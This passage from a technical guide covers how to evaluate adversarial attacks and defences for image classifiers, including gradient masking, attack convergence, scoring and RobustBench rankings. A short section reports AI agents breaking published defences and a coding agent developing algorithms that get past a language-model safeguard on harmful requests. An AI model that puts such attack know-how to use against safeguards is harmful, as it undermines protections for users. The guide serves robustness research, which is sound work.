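| Check | Why it should hold | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps break at least as many images as one | A longer attack can take the same first step and improve on it | Step size too large, or misleading gradients |
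| Robust accuracy never rises with ε | A larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does | The search gets stuck |
| Accuracy falls to zero when ε has no limit | The attacker can swap in an image of another class | Useless gradients, or a bug |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack | Masked gradients |
| More steps or random starts change little | A finished search gains nothing from extra time | The attack stopped too early |
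| Gradients are not zero | A zero gradient gives the attack no direction | Rounding, or extreme outputs |

The test with unlimited ε is especially useful because the evaluator knows in advance that true robust accuracy is zero, so any image still classified correctly is one that the attack missed. Robust accuracy also has a known ceiling at some smaller limits. At an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On MNIST, an attacker can turn at least half the digits into a digit of another class within an L2 distance of 9.

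White-box and black-box attacks are best compared image by image, because averages can hide a failed attack. Suppose a white-box attack breaks 60 of 100 images and a black-box attack breaks 40. If 15 of those 40 survived the white-box attack, robust accuracy is at most 25%, not the 40% measured with the white-box attack alone. Those 15 images are also the place to start looking for the fault in the white-box attack.

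A black-box attack beating a gradient-based one is strong evidence of masked gradients, but the opposite result is only weak evidence against them. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, the score-based attack that estimates gradients from random patterns. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except one, and the paper concludes that only that type masks its gradients. But SPSA used just 16 random samples per estimate, or 32 for one family of models, on images with 784 pixels, so it might have lost to PGD even on a model with partly masked gradients.

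Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether an attack has run for enough steps by doubling the number and seeing whether it succeeds on more images. At an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one published attack needed a million. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a short attack needs a better justification than saving computation. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying random starts at least once, and report that ten or more work well. Random starts made almost no difference to the adversarially trained models that Melis and colleagues tested, but a new defence may behave differently.

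Plotting the loss at each step shows whether the attack is still making progress, but shows little about the model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small clothing-image classifiers, using 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss curves of adversarially trained networks looked similar even when their robust accuracies were far apart. The number of steps before the predicted label changed separated the networks more clearly.

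Two further checks use models already known to be weak. If an attack is new, the evaluator can run it on a defence that others have broken. If a defence has several parts, the evaluator can remove the protective ones and attack what remains, which should be easy to break. Carlini and colleagues warn that passing such checks does not prove a defence is robust, because a useless defence could satisfy every item on their list.

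### Gradients lost to rounding

Masked gradients have several causes. Rounding and JPEG compression have zero gradients almost everywhere, and random steps make gradients noisy. A weak form of adversarial training that uses only one-step attacks can also give a network misleading gradients near each training image, so that FGSM fails while stronger attacks succeed. Talluri cites a similar finding for some settings of TRADES, a well-established adversarial training method.

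Gradients can vanish even in a classifier with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six types of classifier to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. They did not use models from real vote-counting machines. They trained one set on clearly blank or filled bubbles and another on a mix that included artificial, ambiguous marks. On the first step of PGD, a ResNet-20 trained on clear marks had a gradient of exactly zero for all 1,000 images tested.

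They traced the problem to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a classifier is almost certain of its answer. For one filled-in image, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so the probability of "blank" was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the software returned zero. The predicted probabilities then matched the correct answer exactly, which left no gradient. For a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability was about 10⁻¹⁶, large enough to give a usable gradient.

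The standard checks exposed the fault. With ε at 255/255, which allows any image, a single FGSM step reduced the robust accuracy of the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks to 0%, while PGD, MIM and APGD left it at 100%. For the version trained with ambiguous marks, robust accuracy under APGD rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as ε grew from 4/255 to 16/255.

The usual remedy, the DLR loss, doesn't work with only two labels, so Mahmood and colleagues used only its numerator, the difference between the two logits. The table shows robust accuracy under APGD with each loss.

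| Classifier | Training marks | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Clear and ambiguous | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20 | Clear and ambiguous | Logit gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Clear and ambiguous | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16 | Clear and ambiguous | Logit gap | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
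| ResNet-20 | Clear only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | Clear only | Logit gap | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

With the new loss, every classifier's score fell to 0% at 255/255, as it should. At 16/255, switching to the new loss lowered the first ResNet-20's score from 64.7% to 0%, but lowered the second's only from 100% to 99.5%. A score that fails the check is therefore unsupported, but not necessarily far too high.

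Mahmood and colleagues also tested the attack on paper. Their attacker is a dishonest ballot printer who wants empty-looking bubbles to count as votes. They altered 500 blank bubbles, printed them on an office laser printer, scanned the pages, and ran the scans through a denoising network before classifying them. At 16/255, which they judged unnoticeable on paper, every classifier misread every altered bubble in digital form. After printing and scanning, the results varied widely:

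| Classifier | Robust accuracy after printing and scanning |
|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 13.6% |
| Twins (transformer) | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 96.2% |
| VGG-16 | 100% |
| Small convolutional network | 100% |

The high scores are weak evidence of robustness because the attack did not account for the printer, the scanner or the denoiser. ResNet-20's score even rose to 99.6% when ε doubled. Small errors in these figures could matter because, in the paper's example of a race with a two-point margin where 12% of voters leave the contest blank, a 10% attack success rate is enough to reverse the result.

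### Attacks that stop too early

An attack can have usable gradients and still stop too soon. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 pretrained vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into features. They trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features for 100 ImageNet classes, then ran PGD at an L2 limit of 0.25. Of the images that ViT-B/16 classified correctly before the attack, 60.1% were still classified correctly after 10 steps of PGD, but only 8.4% were after 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, the figure fell by 2.0 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps.

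The longer attack took 41 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with about two for the shorter one. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether the short run could reveal which encoders would collapse in the long one. They recorded four quantities for each image:

- M is the margin, or how far the correct label's logit is ahead of the runner-up's.
- L is the largest drop in the margin that the gradient at the original image predicts within the limit. Under L2, it equals ε times the length of the gradient.
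- D₁ is the actual drop after one full-size step along that gradient.
- D_k is the largest drop found by the attack with k steps.

They then combined these into three ratios:

$$\lambda=\frac{M}{L},\qquad \kappa=\frac{L-D_1}{L},\qquad \rho_k=\frac{D_k-D_1}{L}.$$

Margin slack, λ, compares the margin with the predicted drop. One-step shortfall, κ, is the share of the predicted drop that the single step failed to achieve. Drift, ρ, is the extra drop that the longer attack found. Together they give the margin left after the attack, in units of L:

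$$m_k=\frac{M-D_k}{L}=\lambda+\kappa-1-\rho_k .$$

The image survives if this is positive. Take two invented images, each with M = 3 and L = 2:

| | D₁ | D₁₀ | Slack | Shortfall | Drift | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second image | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both images are still classified correctly after ten steps, with the same margin. For the first image, one step reduced the margin by about as much as the gradient predicted, and the next nine steps added little. For the second, one step achieved only half the predicted reduction, and most of the total reduction came from changing direction in later steps. With more steps, the second image is therefore more likely than the first to be misclassified.

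The encoders followed this pattern. Median drift after 10 steps had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.811 with the accuracy lost between 10 and 200 steps, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship. The 10-step survival rate, the short attack's headline score, had a correlation of −0.006, so it did not predict which encoders would lose the most accuracy under the longer attack. When Huang and colleagues allowed for similarities within encoder families, the 95% interval for the drift correlation was wide, from 0.423 to 0.945. But they found similar correlations on 11 further encoders (0.882) and under an L∞ limit (0.819).

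Drift is useful for deciding which encoders to run the longer attack on when computing time is limited. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points in that attack. The 11 encoders with the highest drift were all among those 17, compared with five of the 11 with the highest survival rates, which is about as many as a random choice would include.

These were ordinary encoders, and it is unclear how well the method works on robust ones. Four adversarially robust encoders lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps, but the limit of 0.25 was small enough for many ordinary encoders to survive the short attack. The robust encoders had so much margin slack that a longer attack could break little. For the ordinary encoders, even 200 steps weren't always enough. In a five-encoder subset, Huang and colleagues found that 27.9% of images with high shortfall and high drift that had survived 200 steps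 failed at 500.

### Automatic warning signs

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues automated several of the usual checks in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). Each test is for finding one fault and comes with a suggested fix.

| Fault | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the code returns an error | BPDA, which substitutes an approximate gradient |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the gradient over many samples |
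| Discarded success | An earlier step fooled the classifier but the final image does not | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | More steps or a larger step size |
| Wrong target | The image fools the substitute model but not the full defence | Include every part of the defence |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with unlimited ε | Change the loss |

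For example, if the attack's loss improves by 1.5 overall and by 0.03 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 2% of the improvement and the search counts as unfinished. The third fault is an ordinary programming error, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most popular Python attack libraries.

They repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, then applied the repairs. Most of the original evaluations were already known to be flawed. The table also gives the results of APGD with its two usual losses, without any repairs.

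| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, which makes outputs extreme | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial images | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
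| Rejection of unusual inputs | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The ensemble needed only 100 attack steps instead of 10. For JPEG, the original attack had targeted the network without the compression, so 78% of the images fooled that network but not the complete classifier. The indicators gave no warnings for two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network (0% robust accuracy) and one of an adversarially trained network (48%).

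They did give warnings for six more recent robust models. For five of these, APGD with unlimited ε failed on two to five of the ten images tested, and for the sixth it failed on all ten. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. That seems reasonable for the sixth, which had a robust accuracy of 90%, but less so for the others. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still search well within 8/255. The paper also doesn't report lower scores for these models from an improved attack.

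### Random post-processing

Some defences choose a random crop, add noise, or make another random change each time they process an image. If r stands for the random numbers and z_r for the resulting logits, the gradient from one draw of r tells the attacker how to fool the classifier on that draw, but the next draw will be different. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead looks for a perturbation that works well on average:

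$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(z_r(x+\delta),y)\big],\qquad \text{gradient}\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(z_{r_i}(x+\delta),y\big).$$

At each step, the attack takes n fresh draws of r, computes a gradient for each, and averages them. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3 under one crop and −1 under another, and the two crops are equally likely. The average is +1, so the pixel should become brighter. An attack that uses a single draw moves it the wrong way half the time. With 20 draws, the average has the wrong sign only about 0.6% of the time, but the attack must compute 20 times as many gradients, or 2,000 over 100 steps.

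A huge number of possible random choices doesn't necessarily make a defence hard to attack. Carlini and colleagues note that a perturbation that works across a moderate number of draws often works on new ones too. They suggest fixing the random numbers at one value and attacking the resulting classifier. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the reason, and something else is probably wrong with the attack. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and track the success rate. Comparing white-box with black-box attacks is less informative for these defences, because random outputs disrupt black-box attacks as well.

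Random classifiers also make scoring harder. An attack may keep an image because it fooled the classifier on one lucky draw, so the evaluator should score the final image on fresh draws. There are several ways to combine repeated trials. If a classifier labels an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, the results are:

| Scoring rule | Chance that the image counts as correct |
|---|---|
| One trial, or the average over many | 90% |
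| Majority vote over three trials | 97% |
| Correct on all of ten trials | 35% |

The average suits an attacker who gets one attempt, and the last rule suits one who can submit the same image ten times. A majority vote is fair only if the deployed classifier also takes one. Whichever rule the evaluator chooses should also apply to clean accuracy, because an unaltered image that the classifier labels correctly 99% of the time passes ten trials in a row only about 90% of the time.

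Pintor and colleagues tested the random transformations from Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper. Robust accuracy was 12% under APGD without averaging and 0% under the repaired attack. The repaired attack averaged 200 samples per step, but it also ran longer and kept the best image it found, so averaging may not explain the whole difference. Averaging can also help against classifiers with no random component. Against k-winners-take-all, the repaired attack averaged gradients over 2,000 nearby points to smooth out the jumps in the output.

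Diffusion-based cleaning is harder to evaluate. The defence adds random noise to the image, then removes it in many small steps using a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise), in the hope that the perturbation disappears too. An attacker has to compute gradients through this long chain of random steps, and many early evaluations used approximate gradients and few random draws. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly, sampled the randomness properly, and found that the defence's robustness collapsed, even in versions that took a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion with a tool called DiffHammer. Talluri suggests using at least 50 random draws in future evaluations.

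However, approximate gradients are sometimes more useful than exact ones. When Räber and colleagues tested repeated JPEG compression, gradients through a single round worked far better than gradients through all 50. Trying both kinds is therefore worthwhile against any defence with a long chain of steps.

### Designing an attack for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed around what could defeat a particular defence, which no fixed set of attacks can cover in advance. Standard attacks and their settings are based on experience with earlier defences, and a new defence may break an assumption behind them. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, APGD with the DLR loss completely broke distillation, while cross-entropy loss barely affected it. Cross-entropy did far better than DLR against the detector of adversarial images. DLR failed against the defence that rejects unusual inputs because the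 model gave nearly equal scores to every label, which made the loss's denominator extremely small.

Running both losses, as AutoAttack does, would have handled those cases but not JPEG compression, where the attack needs a replacement for the missing gradient. Pintor and colleagues could detect an attack that was aimed at the wrong target or had stopped making progress, but they could not fully automate the repair. In both cases, someone has to understand the defence well enough to choose a better approximation or loss.

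Much of the remaining work is ordinary programming. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the defences in their 2018 study as attacking them. AI agents can take on some of this work, and *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do it. It contains 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy.

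Their agent worked through four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, take one FGSM step, and extend that to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in that first version, it completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. The most common obstacle in the first stage was complicated code that altered the image before classification. In the second, it was usually a step with no obvious differentiable version. In one case, the model invented a gradient that added up the input pixels. When a defence had masked gradients, the agent could take PGD steps but never found the right way to repair the gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

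A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher scores:

| System | Simplified defences broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 performed almost equally well on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the published ones. Scores on simplified defences are therefore a poor guide to performance on research code. The three Claude models date from 2024 and 2025, and AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now.

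Agents can also improve the attacks themselves. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had a coding agent develop new algorithms from existing programs for attacking language models. Against one safeguard model, the new algorithms succeeded on up to 40% of harmful requests, compared with at most 10% for existing methods.

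## Scores, samples and leaderboards

Once the attack has finished, the evaluator knows whether the classifier labelled each image correctly before and after it. The evaluator computes scores by counting these results, but papers divide by different totals and combine attacks in different ways, and many do not account for sampling error.

### Three scores and their denominators

Let h(x) = f(g(x)) be the label from the complete classifier, x′ the attacked version of x, t the target label in a targeted attack, and N the number of test images. The usual scores are

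$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{\#\{i: h(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } h(x'_i)=y_i\}}{N},$$

$$\text{untargeted success rate}=\frac{\#\{i: h(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } h(x'_i)\ne y_i\}}{\#\{i: h(x_i)=y_i\}},\qquad \text{targeted success rate}=\frac{\#\{i: h(x'_i)=t_i\}}{N}.$$

The definitions of the two success rates come from Dong and colleagues. Accuracy in their formula depends only on whether the predicted label is correct after the attack, so an attack that accidentally corrects a mistake raises the score.

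Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an untargeted attack and 450 after it. Robust accuracy is 450/1,000, or 45%. The attack success rate is 450/900, or 50%, because the attack could only spoil images that were correct to begin with. A paper that divided all 550 errors by 1,000 would report a success rate of 55%, which credits the attack with 100 errors that the classifier made by itself. The first two figures are linked by

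$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{untargeted success rate}).$$

A poor classifier can therefore have a low attack success rate. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a small network trained for provable robustness has a clean accuracy of 44.73% and a robust accuracy of 32.64%, so attacks succeed on 27% of the images it gets right. For standard adversarial training, the figures are 87.14% and 44.04%, a success rate of 49%. Attacks succeed less often against the small network, but its accuracy on attacked images is 11 points lower.

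Targeted success rates are harder to convert to robust accuracy. If 300 of the 1,000 images end up with the target label, robust accuracy may be well below 70%, because many of the other 700 may have a different wrong label. The 1,000 also include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. With ten classes and random targets, about one in nine of those already has the target label, so 100 initial errors add about 11 successes that the attack didn't cause.

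### The worst case, image by image

As in AutoAttack, an image should count as correct only if it survives every attack. Suppose one attack leaves 50% of the 1,000 images correct and another leaves 48%:

| | Survives attack 2 | Fails under attack 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives attack 1 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Fails under attack 1 | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

Robust accuracy is 40%, eight points below the accuracy under the better attack alone. A reader can't calculate this from the two attacks' separate totals. If 900 images were classified correctly before the attacks, those totals would be consistent with any robust accuracy from 8% to 48%.

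Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, called this way of scoring attack bundling and showed how much the alternative can underestimate the error rate. If each of n attacks breaks a different one of n images, the strongest attack has an error rate of only 1/n, but together the attacks break every image.

Reporting a separate score for each attack without a joint score can also make a broken model look partly robust. Torp and colleagues attacked a face classifier that used a privacy defence called MID, with 1,024 images and ε = 0.031. The classifier still labelled 88.8% of the images correctly under Square Attack, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each of two versions of APGD. These scores average 27%, but it labelled no image correctly under all four attacks.

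The gap is smaller when the attacks resemble each other. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a joint score for FGSM, two lengths of PGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack. One CIFAR-10 defence had 51.07% accuracy under the strongest single attack, a joint score of 49.73%, and 48.10% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several altered images and submit the best, which an attacker with a copy of the model can do in private. For an attacker with no copy and only one upload, Goodfellow suggests submitting the version that fools the most substitute models.

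### How much a sample can mislead

Another 1,000 images from the same source would give a slightly different score. If a share p of N randomly chosen images survives, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

and about 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the value for the whole source. For a robust accuracy of 45%, that gives these margins:

| Images | 95% margin |
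|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

Using ten times as many images shrinks the margin of error only about threefold. This margin accounts only for which images were sampled, not for any weakness in the attack.

An example in the tutorial for the RobustBench software, by Croce and colleagues, shows how unreliable a small sample can be. It runs two of AutoAttack's four attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images and gets a robust accuracy of 52%. The same model scores 59.53% under the full AutoAttack on the whole test set. Using fewer attacks should have given a higher figure, so those 50 images must be harder than average.

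Scores for single classes have the same problem. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied widely between classes and was especially low for "deer" under L∞ attacks. In a sample of 1,000 scanned pages with about 60 per document type, the margin of error for each type is around ±13 points, so only very large differences between types are meaningful.

Randomness in the attack matters far less, at least for AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues repeated it with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy never exceeded 0.02 points. Training adds more variation. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports an average of 50.45% for a fast form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.20 over four training runs. That average is 0.46 points above the strongest published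 fast method, less than half the sampling margin for 10,000 images. The improvement could still be real, because both methods were tested on the same images. But the paper took the other methods' scores from an existing benchmark, so it couldn't compare the methods image by image.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images and a reduced attack, and its scores are about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench. The reduced attack would tend to raise the scores, but the sampling margin with 2,500 images is about ±2 points, so the choice of images could explain the whole difference.

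### Comparing two models on the same images

Suppose model A has a robust accuracy of 45% and model B has 42%, each on 1,000 images. If the two samples are separate, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. If both models were tested on the same images, the evaluator can look only at the images on which their results differ. Both cases below have the same totals.

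| | Both correct | Only A correct | Only B correct | Neither correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | 400 | 50 | 20 | 530 |
| Dissimilar models | 220 | 230 | 200 | 350 |

If the models were equally robust, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. With b images that only A gets right and c that only B gets right, McNemar's test computes

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be chance. For the similar models, z = 30/√70, or about 3.6, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand comparisons. For the dissimilar ones, z = 30/√430, or about 1.4, and chance would produce a gap that large around 15% of the time.

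So a small lead can be convincing only if the models rarely disagree. A lead of seven images passes the exact form of the test only if the trailing model beats the leader on at most one image. Publishing the result for every image lets others run the test later. The attacks should also be equally thorough for both models, because the test can't distinguish a more robust model from one that was attacked less effectively.

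### Certified accuracy

An attack proves that some images can be broken. A verifier tries to prove the opposite, that no perturbation within ε changes the label. The share of images that are correctly labelled and have such a proof is the certified accuracy, and it can't exceed the true robust accuracy R:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;R\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy under attack}.$$

The earlier linear classifier provides an example of a robustness proof. Its margin on the example image was 0.30, and the absolute values of its weights added up to 3.5, so an L∞ attacker can lower the margin by at most 3.5ε. The label is therefore certain to stay the same for any ε below 0.30/3.5, or about 0.086. For a deep network, a verifier can usually compute only a conservative estimate of how far the scores can move, so an image it can't prove safe may still be safe. Croce and colleagues note that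 this is a particular problem for networks trained without certification in mind.

The small network with 32.64% on RobustBench was trained that way, and its certified accuracy is 32.24%. Of the 10,000 test images, 3,224 are provably safe and 6,736 are misclassified either before or after the attack, which leaves 40 undecided. Hardly any evaluation is this precise, but the training that made it possible left the network with a clean accuracy below 45%.

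A certified score is a lower bound on robust accuracy and an attack-based score is an upper bound, so ranking one against the other makes no sense. The certified score also depends on the verification software being correct, and Talluri cites a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

### Damage without an attacker

Fog, blur and heavy compression also cause errors, though nobody chooses them to fool the classifier. The usual test set for such damage is ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, which applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. JPEG compression is one of the 15. Mean corruption error (mCE) compares a classifier's error rate E with that of AlexNet for each corruption c and severity s, then averages over the corruptions:

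$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

Dividing a classifier's error on each corruption by AlexNet's keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. If a classifier gets 30% of JPEG images wrong where AlexNet gets 60% wrong, its corruption error for JPEG is 50%. If it gets 60% of fog images wrong where AlexNet gets 80% wrong, its corruption error for fog is 75%, and the average of the two is 62.5%. Lower is better, and a classifier worse than AlexNet scores above 100%.

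RobustBench uses a simpler score, the average accuracy over all corruptions and severities. Neither score bounds robust accuracy, because both average results over fixed corruptions, with no search for the worst case. For JPEG, the corruption test amounts to the control run described earlier, with compression but no attack.

Robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions overlap only partly. On CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog, an ordinary network in the RobustBench tutorial scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions. On the RobustBench leaderboard for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a network trained against L2 attacks scores 84.90%, and one trained on Gaussian noise scores 85.04%. The second score carries a warning that Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions.

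Post-processing can change these rankings too. Until May 2022, the RobustBench software enlarged the ImageNet-C images to 256 pixels and cropped them back to 224, although they were already 224 pixels wide. When the maintainers removed this step, the top two models swapped places.

### How RobustBench ranks defences

To test models against attacks, RobustBench fixes the norm and ε for each dataset and runs AutoAttack on every model. Its maintainers run the attacks themselves instead of relying on the developers' results. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, but the maintainers temporarily accept entries without the network and mark them as unverified.

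RobustBench excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random components or per-image optimisation, because no standard attack handles them reliably. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may discourage research on such defences. The rule also excludes any document classifier that rounds or JPEG-compresses uploaded images, unless the developers submit the network without that step.

The leaderboard lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy that any valid attack has achieved, and it ranks models by the second. Outsiders can submit stronger attacks, some of which have changed the ranking. The table shows four cases in which developers added a component to an existing robust network. MeanSparse replaces internal features close to their average with that average, and the neural ODE block processes features by solving a differential equation.

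| Added component | Network alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on a 2021 CIFAR-10 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the component appeared to help under AutoAttack but did slight harm under a stronger attack. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was APGD with BPDA, which replaces the component's gradient with an approximation. For the neural ODE block, it used images crafted on the original network. AutoAttack is supposed to warn users when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, but RobustBench shows no such warning for MeanSparse.

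Corrected scores are slow to spread. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still named the first MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%.

An outside attack counts only if it stays within the stated perturbation limit. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about research papers. They say that showing L∞ perturbations can break an L2 defence is useful, but doesn't refute the defence's claim.

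### The current top scores

In April 2026, these were the leading CIFAR-10 entries at an L∞ limit of 8/255:

| Rank | Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same, with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 2024 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
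| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The top two networks are 61 images apart out of 10,000. That gap would not be convincing if they had been tested on separate samples, but they were tested on the same images and the second is a modified copy of the first, so they probably agree on most of them. If they disagree on fewer than about 970, a paired test would show that the first is significantly better at the 5% level.

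*VanillaBench* counted 98 robust models on this leaderboard, none newer than 2024, and better results exist elsewhere. Wu, Song and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 95.76% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025). They compare the robust accuracy with 71.07%, the leaderboard's top score when they consulted it, which gives a lead of 3.9 points. The top score is now 73.71%, which reduces the lead to 1.26 points.

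Much of the gain came from more training and a larger model, not just the type of network named in their title. After 2,000 passes through the training data, their smaller transformer scored 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for a WideResNet-70-16. The 74.97% came from a larger transformer after 10,000 passes. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) similarly argues that RobustBench entries differ so much in network design, training cost and use of synthetic images that the ranking can't show which training method is best. The current leader, for example, used 300 million synthetic images.

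### Overfitting to one benchmark

AutoAttack is fixed, so developers who keep the version of a defence that scores best against it will sometimes unintentionally keep one that makes AutoAttack fail without making the classifier more robust. The MeanSparse results look like an example, and they are the main reason to treat a new record as provisional until someone has tried an adaptive attack.

Reusing the same test images is a second worry, but the evidence on it is more reassuring. Croce and colleagues tested models from the leaderboard on other image collections with the same ten classes. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on those collections, so the ranking wasn't just due to the particular 10,000 test images. However, that analysis predates all of the models now at the top of the leaderboard.

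The choice of threat model matters more. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 models face attacks under several norms. Talluri also cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that covers 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths. When the attacker could pick the worst combination, the models did worse than random guessing.

Attacks can also overfit to the models they are tested on. For years, researchers tested new attacks mainly on two well-known robust networks. Croce and colleagues report that the best and second-best attacks on one of these networks differed by 0.03 percentage points, or three images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which runs each attack on many models and measures, over a range of perturbation sizes, how close it comes to the best result from all the attacks combined.

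### What a report should state, and what software assumes

Someone who wants to repeat an evaluation needs at least the following:

- **Images:** the dataset, the number of images, how the evaluator chose them, and a list of their identifiers.
- **Model:** the trained weights, the training data including any synthetic images, and the number of training runs.
- **Processing:** every step before the network, in order, with its settings and library version, and whether it comes before or after the attack.
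- **Limit:** the norm, ε, the pixel scale, and whether the attacked image was rounded to whole levels.
- **Attack:** the software version, loss, number of steps, step size, restarts, target labels and query budget, and any substitute gradient or averaging over random draws.
- **Scoring:** the denominator, the treatment of images that were wrong from the start, and the rule for combining attacks or repeated trials.
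- **Results:** clean accuracy with and without post-processing, the score under each attack and jointly, the sampling margin, and ideally a file with the outcome for every image.

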